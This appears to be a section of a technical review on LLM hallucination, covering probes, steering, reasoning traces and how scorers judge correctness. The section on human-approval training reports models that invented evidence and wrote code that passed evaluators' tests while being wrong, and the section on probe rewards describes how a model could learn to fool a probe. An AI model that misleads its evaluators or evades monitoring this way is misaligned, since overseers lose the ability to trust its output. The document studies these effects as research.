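| Text to check | Trained on GPT-4o-mini's maths only | Maths and code from both writers added |
|---|---|---|
| Maths by GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Code by GPT-4o-mini | 49.4 | 73.6 |
| Maths by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Code by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.4 | 68.2 |

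The extra training greatly improved the results for code but hardly helped with Gemini's maths. A company that switches models would therefore need to retest its detector.

TokenHD did well where theory suggests a detector should, on errors that can be found from the text alone, such as an invalid step in algebra. An invented legal citation, however, may look normal. To recognise it as false, the detector would have to have learned which cases exist or look the case up.

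### Errors that an alarm can't repair

A check may flag an error only after the model has written more text that depends on it. Suppose a model has written "Smith" when the answer is "Jones", and the check first flags Smith's date of birth. Correcting the date produces a true statement about the wrong person. The program has to go back and replace the name, then rewrite everything that depended on it. Some methods do return to an earlier token, but Huang points out that a fair test should give competing methods the same amount of extra computation. Token-Guard's local repair rewrites a weak token and its immediate neighbours but keeps the later segments, so text that depends on a wrong name can remain.

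Changing a token helps only if a better candidate is available, so timing makes no difference when the model lacks the fact. Huang and colleagues found that when assistants made confident errors, the right name was outside the top 50 candidates in more than a third of cases. Rejecting the first choice would usually have produced another wrong name. If an alarm had flagged *Bryant v. State* in the Georgia prosecutor's brief, asking the model for a replacement could have produced another invented case. The useful responses would have been to search a database of real cases or leave the citation out.

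## Representation-level methods: reading and changing a model's internal states

Representation-level methods act earlier than token-level ones, on the hidden states from which the model computes its token scores. (DoLa also reads the layers, but it changes only the scores.)

Researchers can use a probe to read a model's hidden states and predict an error, or use steering to change those states and try to prevent one. Probes usually predict errors better than chance. Steering can make a model more cautious or more willing to answer, but there is much less evidence that it replaces wrong facts with right ones. Users of a commercial chatbot depend on the developer to apply these methods, as they do for most token-level methods.

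### How to build a probe and a steering vector

To train a probe, researchers collect answers, label each one true or false, and record the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a weight for each number in h, plus a constant b, so that the formula

estimated chance that the answer is true = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

gives high values for true answers and low ones for false answers. Here w · h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results.

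Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A common way to make a steering vector uses the same labelled examples:

v = mean hidden state for true answers − mean hidden state for false answers

While the model writes, the program replaces h with h + αv at the chosen layers, where α sets the strength.

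Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the mean is (3, 1) for true answers and (1, 2) for false ones, so v = (2, −1). A new answer has the hidden state (1, 3). A probe with weights (2, −1) and b = 0 gives it a score of −1, or an estimated 27% chance of being true. Steering with α = 0.5 moves the state to (2, 2.5), which raises the probe's estimate to 82%.

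The probe's estimate was bound to rise, because the edit moved the state in the direction the probe measures. The answer improves only if the model's later layers use that direction to produce the output. A probe may instead detect something that only correlates with errors. For example, models make more mistakes about obscure people, so a probe could predict errors well by detecting obscurity. Moving the hidden state towards the pattern for famous people would then raise the estimate without adding facts the model lacks, such as a person's date of birth.

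### Inference-Time Intervention

The best-known positive result comes from Li, Patel and colleagues' *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They trained a separate probe on each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. They used 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, built from TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly.

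The researchers then picked the 48 heads with the best probes and used the difference in means to make a steering vector for each. They added these vectors at every token the model wrote, at a strength of 15 times the normal variation along each direction. Because the vectors are the same for every question, they can only shift a general tendency, and any correct fact has to come from what the model has already stored.

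TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so its main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The last column below shows the informative share, calculated by dividing the main score by the truthful share. All figures are percentages. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and Li and colleagues used more of the questions to build their vectors.

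| Model and method | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Informative (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 30.5 | 97 |
| LLaMA-7B, steered | 49.1 | 43.5 | 89 |
| LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 |
| LLaMA-7B, examples and steering | 53.5 | 51.4 | 96 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 99 |
| Alpaca, steered | 66.6 | 65.1 | 98 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 93 |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6 | 74.0 | 84 |

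Steering doubled Alpaca's truthfulness while keeping its answers almost as informative. LLaMA-7B's truthfulness rose by 17.5 points, but its uninformative answers also rose by about 8 points, so non-answers could account for nearly half the gain. Li and colleagues found that the model replied "I have no comment" more often as they increased the steering strength, and that the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness eventually fell. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt made LLaMA-7B as truthful as steering did, and its answers were more informative.

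In a separate comparison, steering LLaMA-7B in a random direction raised the combined score only from 30.5% to 31.2%, while steering along the difference in means raised it to 42.3%. The effect therefore depended on the direction and was not just a result of disturbing the model. Steering along the probe's weights raised the score only to 34.8%, even though that direction best separates true answers from false ones.

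Steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary web text. In the same comparison, LLaMA-7B's average loss rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which is like choosing among 11 equally likely tokens instead of 9. For Vicuna, the number of equally likely tokens rose from 14 to 29.

Vectors made from TruthfulQA also raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on other tests, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. But these tests were all multiple-choice, so the gains don't show that the steered model would answer correctly more often when writing its own answers.

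### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A difference in means can mix many properties of the examples, such as topic, length and style. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Most of the coefficients a are zero for any given token. Researchers call each dictionary vector, along with its coefficient, a feature. They can look for the kinds of text that activate a feature and steer a model by adding more of its vector.

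Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that were active on one group but not the other across all four types of name. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers. One feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and one for known names was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men".

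These features affect whether the model answers. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined some of 100 questions about unknown names. It declined almost all of them when the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, which also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature instead, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Overall, though, strengthening that feature reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The edits were strong, using steering vectors about twice as long as the hidden state.

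Part of the mechanism lies in the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name, which attend more to known names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, so steering for caution can prevent a model from retrieving facts it has stored.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. Known-answer features switch this default off when a question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan. The model declined to answer about an unknown "Michael Batkin", but when researchers activated the known-answer features, it quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

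Anthropic reports that the same thing can happen without steering when a model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Familiarity then switches off the default, and the model invents an answer. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models guessed about real but obscure items and abstained on invented ones. A minor court case whose name appears in a few lists of citations would be a likely trigger. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours to analyse.

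Steering with these features changes whether the model answers, without adding any facts about Wilson Brown or Michael Batkin. It can reduce hallucination by making the model abstain more often, but it may also suppress correct answers.

### Detecting errors without correcting them

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested reading and steering in the same seven models. They gave each model 500 questions from TriviaQA and trained probes on the hidden states just before the answer and at its first four tokens. They then used the difference in means to steer each model at its best layer, just before the answer. They tried six strengths, from three standard deviations in one direction to three in the other.

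Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any model at any strength. The table also gives the AUROC of each model's best probe and of a simpler detector that uses the average probability of the answer's tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Probe | Token confidence | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0% |
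| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0% |

Token confidence was a better detector than the probe in the five largest models, by up to 0.101. The gaps for the two largest models are bigger in the paper's text than in its table. The probe, however, can give a warning before the model has written anything, and a program could use that warning to start a search. At that point its AUROC was only 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B, so it would miss many errors and raise many false alarms.

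The seven zeros from steering are weaker evidence than they appear. Most of these models are small and old, and only Qwen2.5-7B was trained as an assistant. The smallest ones probably never stored many of the answers. The edits were also weaker than in earlier work. Roy and colleagues edited a single layer at a single token by at most three standard deviations, while Li and colleagues edited 48 heads at every token by 15. The two scales are not directly comparable because the edits act on different parts of the model, but Li and colleagues' method was clearly stronger.

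The exact zero is also surprising. The seven models gave roughly 2,500 wrong answers in total, and almost any disturbance should correct a few of them by luck. Roy and colleagues report zero corrections even when the models chose their tokens at random, where asking again would normally correct some answers. They don't report how often steering changed an answer, so it is hard to tell whether it changed answers without correcting them or had almost no effect.

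### Medical questions and random controls

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Readable but Not Controllable* (July 2026). They tested three medical models and one general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four sets of medical questions: two from medical exams and two from PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of research papers.

The researchers trained probes on individual neurons, the units inside a layer whose outputs add up to its update of the hidden state. They then tested three kinds of steering on held-out questions. The first changed the neurons most associated with errors, the second used the main direction of variation between right and wrong answers, and the third used the difference in means. The controls were random neurons, unrelated directions and an edit of zero strength.

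Changing the selected neurons shifted the models' output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so it could be due to chance. Stronger edits did not produce more right answers within the range tested. Targeted steering did not do significantly better than the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Some of those comparisons had fewer than 50 wrong answers, so they could have missed a real effect, but the exam sets had many more and also showed no advantage.

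These edits were also confined to one layer, but the random controls make this negative result more convincing than Roy and colleagues'. It shows that the targeted edits had some effect on the output and that choosing neurons by their link to errors added little or nothing.

The probes in this study had AUROCs from 0.767 to 0.863, higher than Roy and colleagues' probes, but these scores seem to pool four question sets that differ greatly in difficulty. PMC-LLaMA got about 75% of one set of exam questions wrong and only 7% of one PubMedQA set. A detector could score well just by identifying which set a question came from. The third column below shows the AUROC such a detector would get, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers in each set.

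| Model | Probe | Recognising the question set only | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.72 | 0.736 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.77 | 0.497 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.76 | 0.266 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.67 | 0.764 |

For PMC-LLaMA and Meditron, a detector that only recognised which set a question came from would do almost as well as the probe. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested probes on the US exam questions alone, they scored 0.59 and 0.58 for these two models, barely better than guessing, while Llama's probe still scored 0.79. Mixing the sets may also explain why token confidence did so badly. Its score of 0.266 for PMC-LLaMA means that the model was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so treating high confidence as the warning sign would have scored 0.734.

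A clinic would also care about false alarms. When Llama's detector was set to catch 80% of wrong answers, only 47% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The probes also transferred poorly to new kinds of question. Llama's probe scored 0.83 on the expert-labelled PubMedQA questions it was trained for, but 0.54 on the US exam questions.

Another experiment shows that a high probe score can be misleading. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the hidden states of the two versions almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.9997, but the score fell almost to chance when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. Fine-tuning on either kind of answer also changed the hidden states markedly, so part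 of what a probe detects in such a study may be unrelated to truth. Steering was inconclusive, partly because edits strong enough to change a model's behaviour also damaged its fluency.

### Larger and more selective edits

The failed tests used simple edits, and more elaborate ones might do better. Huang reviews 48 works on changing internal states, 29 of them from 2026. Many edit several layers or adapt the change to the current hidden state. A simple adaptive edit could be written as

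h_new = h + g(h) × αv

where g(h) is close to 1 when a probe predicts an error and close to 0 otherwise. This leaves most right answers alone, which a constant push does not. It still moves every risky answer in the same direction, however. A more flexible edit chooses its direction from the hidden state as well:

h_new = h + a₁(h)b₁ + a₂(h)b₂ + …

Here b₁ and b₂ are fixed directions, and the current state determines how much of each to add. Other methods rotate the hidden state instead of adding to it, or avoid directions that are likely to disturb the model's attention.

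An edit's effect also depends on when it is made. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt determines the first token of the answer. Later tokens have their own hidden states, which an edit to the prompt's hidden states affects only indirectly, through attention. Roy and colleagues' edit may therefore have weakened over longer answers. This could explain only part of its failure, because answers to trivia questions are short and the first token often determines which name the model gives.

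Adaptive edits can also fail in new ways. Huang points out that an edit guided by the model's confidence will not help when the model is confidently wrong, and that an edit that keeps the hidden state near its earlier course may suppress useful new evidence. He recommends testing a proposed direction on reworded statements and against random edits of the same size. In a related test from one study he describes, pushing hidden states along a "truth" direction made a model label true statements as false and false ones as true. This shows that the model uses the direction to judge statements it is given, but producing a missing name is a different task.

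### Detecting errors in long answers and reasoning traces

Probes may be more useful for flagging likely errors than for guiding steering. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2B, active just before the model answers, that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. In 2025, Obeso and others trained probes that flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers as the model writes them. Such a probe could mark a doubtful case name for a lawyer to check, instead of attaching one general warning to a whole brief.

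Long reasoning traces are harder to monitor because a false step can affect many later ones. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 traces from three models, treating each sentence as a step. Claude 4.5 labelled the steps, and human experts checked a sample. One probe estimates whether the current step introduces an error. A second estimates whether the reasoning so far depends on an error, as it may even after several correct steps.

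The step probe had AUROCs of 0.878 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.867 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.933 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how well the second probe judged the final answer. The last column gives the accuracy of a detector that assigns every answer the more common label.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Always giving the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 78.0% | 73.5% |
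| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.811 | 76.1% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.922 | 87.5% | 51.7% |

The probe's 78% accuracy for Llama is only slightly better than labelling every answer as wrong would have achieved, because nearly three-quarters of Llama's final answers were wrong. The probe was far more informative for the distilled model, the only one of the three trained to write long reasoning traces.

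The step probes in Llama caught only about a third of the false steps in the first third of a trace, but more than 80% in the last third. Early warnings would be the most valuable, because the program could stop the model before it builds on the mistake. Lu and colleagues tested only detection, not whether acting on the warnings would produce better answers.

*Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of this difficulty to irrelevant and repeated steps in the traces, which make wrong final answers harder to detect. In a test on competition maths, attention from the final answer to informative steps was about three times as high as to irrelevant steps and twice as high as to repeated ones. The researchers trained a small network to recognise this difference and remove the irrelevant and repeated steps before the trace reaches a detector. This improved detection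 on TruthfulQA by up to 18.7%. The method doesn't change the answers themselves, so any benefit to the user depends on what is done after an answer is flagged.

### Probes as training rewards

Developers can also use a probe's output to train a model, which changes its parameters instead of editing its hidden states during each answer. This is attractive for long factual answers, because a probe is much cheaper to run than a web search for every claim. In a simple version,

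reward = usefulness − λ × total risk the probe assigns to the claims

where λ sets the penalty for risky claims. Unlike a steering vector, the training can teach the model different responses to different questions, such as abstaining on one and recalling related facts on another.

The model may learn to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate. If the probe reads the hidden states of the model being trained, training may change those states so that the probe no longer flags errors. Applying the probe to a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the text would prevent this, but the trained model could still learn to write the kinds of false claims that the probe misses. A developer would therefore need to check the results with a method that does not use the probe. As with other rewards for precision, the model could also score well by making fewer claims.

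### When changing hidden states can correct an answer

In one experiment, Anthropic researchers replaced one specific fact with another in Claude's internal states. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, Claude answers "Austin", and features for Texas are active while it produces the answer. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If a model had wrongly placed Dallas in California, replacing the California features with Texas features might similarly correct its answer.

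The edit worked because the model had stored both capitals and the researchers knew which intermediate fact to replace. A user who knew which fact was wrong would have little need for the edit. General-purpose steering has to work without that knowledge, so it is most likely to work on facts that a model has stored but does not express, like those that Calderon and colleagues recovered by turning thinking on. It may also work well on common misconceptions, because the training data often contains both the myth and its correction, and steering away from myths in general could bring out the correction. This may be why steering did much better on TruthfulQA than on trivia.

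If a model never stored a fact, steering can at best make it abstain. To test whether missing knowledge explains why steering fails to correct answers, researchers could sort a model's wrong answers by whether it had stored the fact, as Calderon and colleagues did, then apply the same steering vector and a random one to both groups. If the explanation is right, nearly all the corrections beyond those the random vector produces should be in the group with stored facts. Roy and colleagues did not sort their questions this way. GPT-2 Small got 87% of them wrong and may have had few stored answers to bring out. Qwen2.5-7B answered most of them correctly and had probably stored some of the answers it missed, so missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for why steering corrected none of its errors.

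## Telling correct answers from convincing ones

To count correct answers, researchers need a person or program that can recognise them. The scorer in a published test is usually a word-matching program or another language model, and in professional use it is a lawyer or clinician with little time. Any of them can mistake fluency for correctness. If a scorer accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, a method whose true accuracy is a will have

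measured accuracy = s × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and the scorer accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The measured accuracy is 65%. If a new method only makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that the scorer accepts 45% of them, measured accuracy rises to 75%, although the model still gets only 60% of questions right.

### Training on human approval

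Developers train assistants partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training rewards answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training changes people's ability to spot errors.

One model answered two-option questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Another wrote Python programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Readers without a time limit determined the true labels for the answers, and a full set of software tests determined them for the programs. The table gives percentages before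 and after training, and the change in approval in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

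The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. For programs, approval and error rates rose by almost the same amount, which implies that nearly all the additional approvals went to programs that did not work.

Lack of effort does not explain this, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions fitted its argument better. In one case it made up passages of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators thought of.

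Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness instead of approval. Those models gave more correct answers, and their errors misled people far less often. The reward therefore causes the problem, as it does when rewarding right answers teaches a model to guess. The models were small and dated from 2023 and early 2024, and the programming reward only imitated human testing, so the size of the effect may differ in current products.

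A probe detected planted faults in another model's programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on errors that arose from ordinary training.

### How explanations affect readers

A model can also mislead readers about its reliability by explaining its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. When people read ordinary explanations, their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.6). The models' token probabilities did better, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

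The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" had about nine. People became more confident as the explanations got longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements).

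Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. People who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Most participants were not experts, and specialists might have done better.

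Reasoning traces might help more, since they show steps that a reader can check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), with 25 high-school graduates for each type of explanation. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers to maths and science problems from an entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and most of the problems were too hard for the participants. The table gives the percentage of answers they accepted.

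| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, and the summary slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. They also conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments, so the smaller differences, including the advantage of the two-sided explanation on wrong answers, could be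 due to chance.

Even so, people who saw a trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and they judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly when they found it helpful, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful.

The format of a trace also affects how well people find errors in it, according to *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). They showed 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats and planted a single error in some of the traces. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the preferred formats, they also raised more false alarms about correct traces, and they trusted the reasoning highly but were little inclined to check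 it. The planted errors were wrong calculations or false premises, which may be easier to locate than errors a model makes itself.

People may also report less trust in a model without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches claims in an answer about research papers with the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, so a product team that measured only trust would have reported a success. But the study found no significant change in how much participants relied on the model, though with so few people it could have missed a moderate change.

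### Scorers that count words

Automatic scorers have weaknesses too. Many researchers who build hallucination detectors have used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries, to judge which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) audits this practice.

The version called ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the reply and the answer key. If a reply of n words contains all r words of the key in order, its score is

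ROUGE-L = 2r / (n + r)

Researchers often count a reply as wrong if it scores below 0.3 for word overlap with the answer key. Suppose the key is "KRAS G12C". The correct reply "The drug targets the mutant protein KRAS G12C in some lung cancers" has 12 words and scores 4/14, or 0.29, so it fails. The wrong reply "KRAS G12D" shares one of its two words with the key and scores 0.5, so it passes. With a two-word key, any correct reply longer than 11 words fails.

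The audit compared ROUGE and a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, with three human annotators on 200 answers. The judge's agreement with the annotators was 0.72, ROUGE's was 0.14, and the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the figures do not describe ordinary answers.

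Some detectors looked much worse when answers were labelled by a different method. A detector based on the average confidence of Mistral-7B's tokens had an AUROC of 0.852 on one set of questions with labels from ROUGE, and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score; dividing by the original score gives 31%. The detector lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. Semantic entropy fell less than most methods, from 0.836 to 0.729 on the same questions.

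Reply length explains part of this. The two models' wrong answers tended to be longer than their right ones, and ROUGE marks long replies as wrong whether or not they are, so a detector can score well by measuring length. In one comparison on Llama 3.1-8B, a detector that measured only how much the length varied across ten answers averaged 0.751, close to semantic entropy's 0.773. In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's replies without changing any facts, and the AUROC measured with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

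The audit's preferred judge is also biased, because it counts refusals as hallucinations. A detector can therefore get credit for flagging "I don't know", even though that answer misleads nobody.

Scoring by meaning does not settle whether answers are correct either. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) scored the same answers by matching text and by comparing meaning. On HaluEval, prompting Llama 3.1-8B to reason step by step raised its score by 6 points with text matching and by 37 with meaning comparison. On TriviaQA, the score rose by 2 points with text matching and fell by 0.4 with meaning comparison. Text matching may have missed many correct paraphrases, or meaning comparison may have accepted wrong answers in longer explanations. Blind human checks of a sample would show which happened.

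### Models as readers of evidence

Language models are increasingly used as readers, to grade other models and to weigh sources for users. *Trust, but Don't Verify* found that impossible statistics barely reduced models' trust in a source, whether thinking was on or off. It also tested how a source's style affects models.

Each model read a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company retains. The researchers changed only one analyst's message. Some versions gave a bare estimate, some described a sensible method with valid statistics, and others kept the same method but made the statistics impossible. One claimed a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customer accounts. The standard formula gives

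75% ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 73.3% to 76.7%

so the stated interval was more than 50 times too narrow. A final version described a technical method that did not suit the question.

The unsuitable method had little influence on most models, so these models did not simply defer to jargon. The impossible statistics were much more persuasive. When asked which source they would rely on most, six models chose the analyst in 76% to 100% of cases when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst gave only an estimate.

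When the models reviewed that message alone, they identified the narrow interval as impossible at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, the three Claude models questioned it in only 15% to 29% of their reasoning traces, and when they did, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time. A flaw in the marketing example was harder to find because it required knowledge of a particular statistical test. The models identified it in at most 23% of reviews, even when they saw the message alone.

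The researchers also gave the models a checklist of the kinds of flaw to look for. The table shows the analyst's influence on each model's estimate, where 0 means the model followed the other sources and 1 means it followed the analyst. The scores in the checklist columns are the original scores plus the published changes.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
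|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The checklist widened the gap between trust in valid statistics and trust in impossible ones in all six models, from at most 0.10 to between 0.11 and 0.28. Specific checks therefore helped the models tell valid statistics from impossible ones, although imperfectly. *Trust, but Don't Verify* instead concludes that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. The researchers knew which flaws to check for because they had planted them, but someone who asks a model to grade legal briefs would have to guess which checks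 to include.

### When reasoning hides warning signs

Reasoning can correct errors while making the remaining ones harder to detect. Cheng and colleagues first tested this on multiple-choice questions, using the probability a model gave its chosen option to detect errors. Step-by-step prompting raised a distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy on MMLU from 54.6% to 77.4%, but the AUROC, which measures how well that probability separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.72 to 0.64. The AUROC fell in all 18 comparisons they report in detail, across two models, three sets of questions and three reasoning prompts.

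Part of this could be a selection effect. If reasoning corrects the errors that were easiest to detect, the remaining errors will be harder to detect even if no warning sign has disappeared. However, the DeepSeek model also gave its wrong answers much higher probabilities with reasoning than without, so low probability seems to have become a weaker warning sign.

In one example, a model was asked to name the actor Walter Matthau's first film. When prompted to break the problem into parts, it gave a wrong answer but wrote that it relied on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Asking repeatedly still revealed some disagreement, with the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appearing in 3 of 15 answers.

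The evidence from free text is weaker. Cheng and colleagues tested 768 combinations of model, prompt, dataset, scorer and detector, and found that detection became worse with reasoning prompts in 440 of them (57%). If reasoning made no difference, about half would get worse by chance. The result also depends on the scorer. For the seven detectors with a published breakdown, detection became worse in 66% of combinations when answers were scored by text matching, but only 53% when they were scored by meaning. Reasoning prompts clearly made token confidence less useful for detecting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but the results do not show that they make errors harder to detect in general.

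### Controls that isolate a correctness gain

A gain in correctness has several competing explanations, and each needs a different control. The table lists the main controls, each tested against one result from earlier sections.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests | An earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coverage | The model only abstains more | Fails: thinking cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on SimpleQA by 61%, nearly all through abstention |
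| Matched length and compute | Longer answers or extra computation cause the difference | Fails: studies that found more hallucination in DeepSeek-R1's long answers did not match their detail |
| Free text as well as multiple choice | The model ranks supplied answers better but does not write better ones | Fails: Inference-Time Intervention's gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions came from multiple choice only |
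| Random directions or filler text | Any disturbance or extra text would work as well | Fails: steering medical models did no better than changing random neurons |
| Blind expert checks against sources | The scorer prefers one method's style | Passes only in part: HalluHard's judge matched human annotators on 88% of about 120 claims, none from law or medicine |
| Counts of spoiled and repaired answers | A net gain hides new errors | Passes: a study of Qwen3 on TriviaQA counted both when it turned thinking on |

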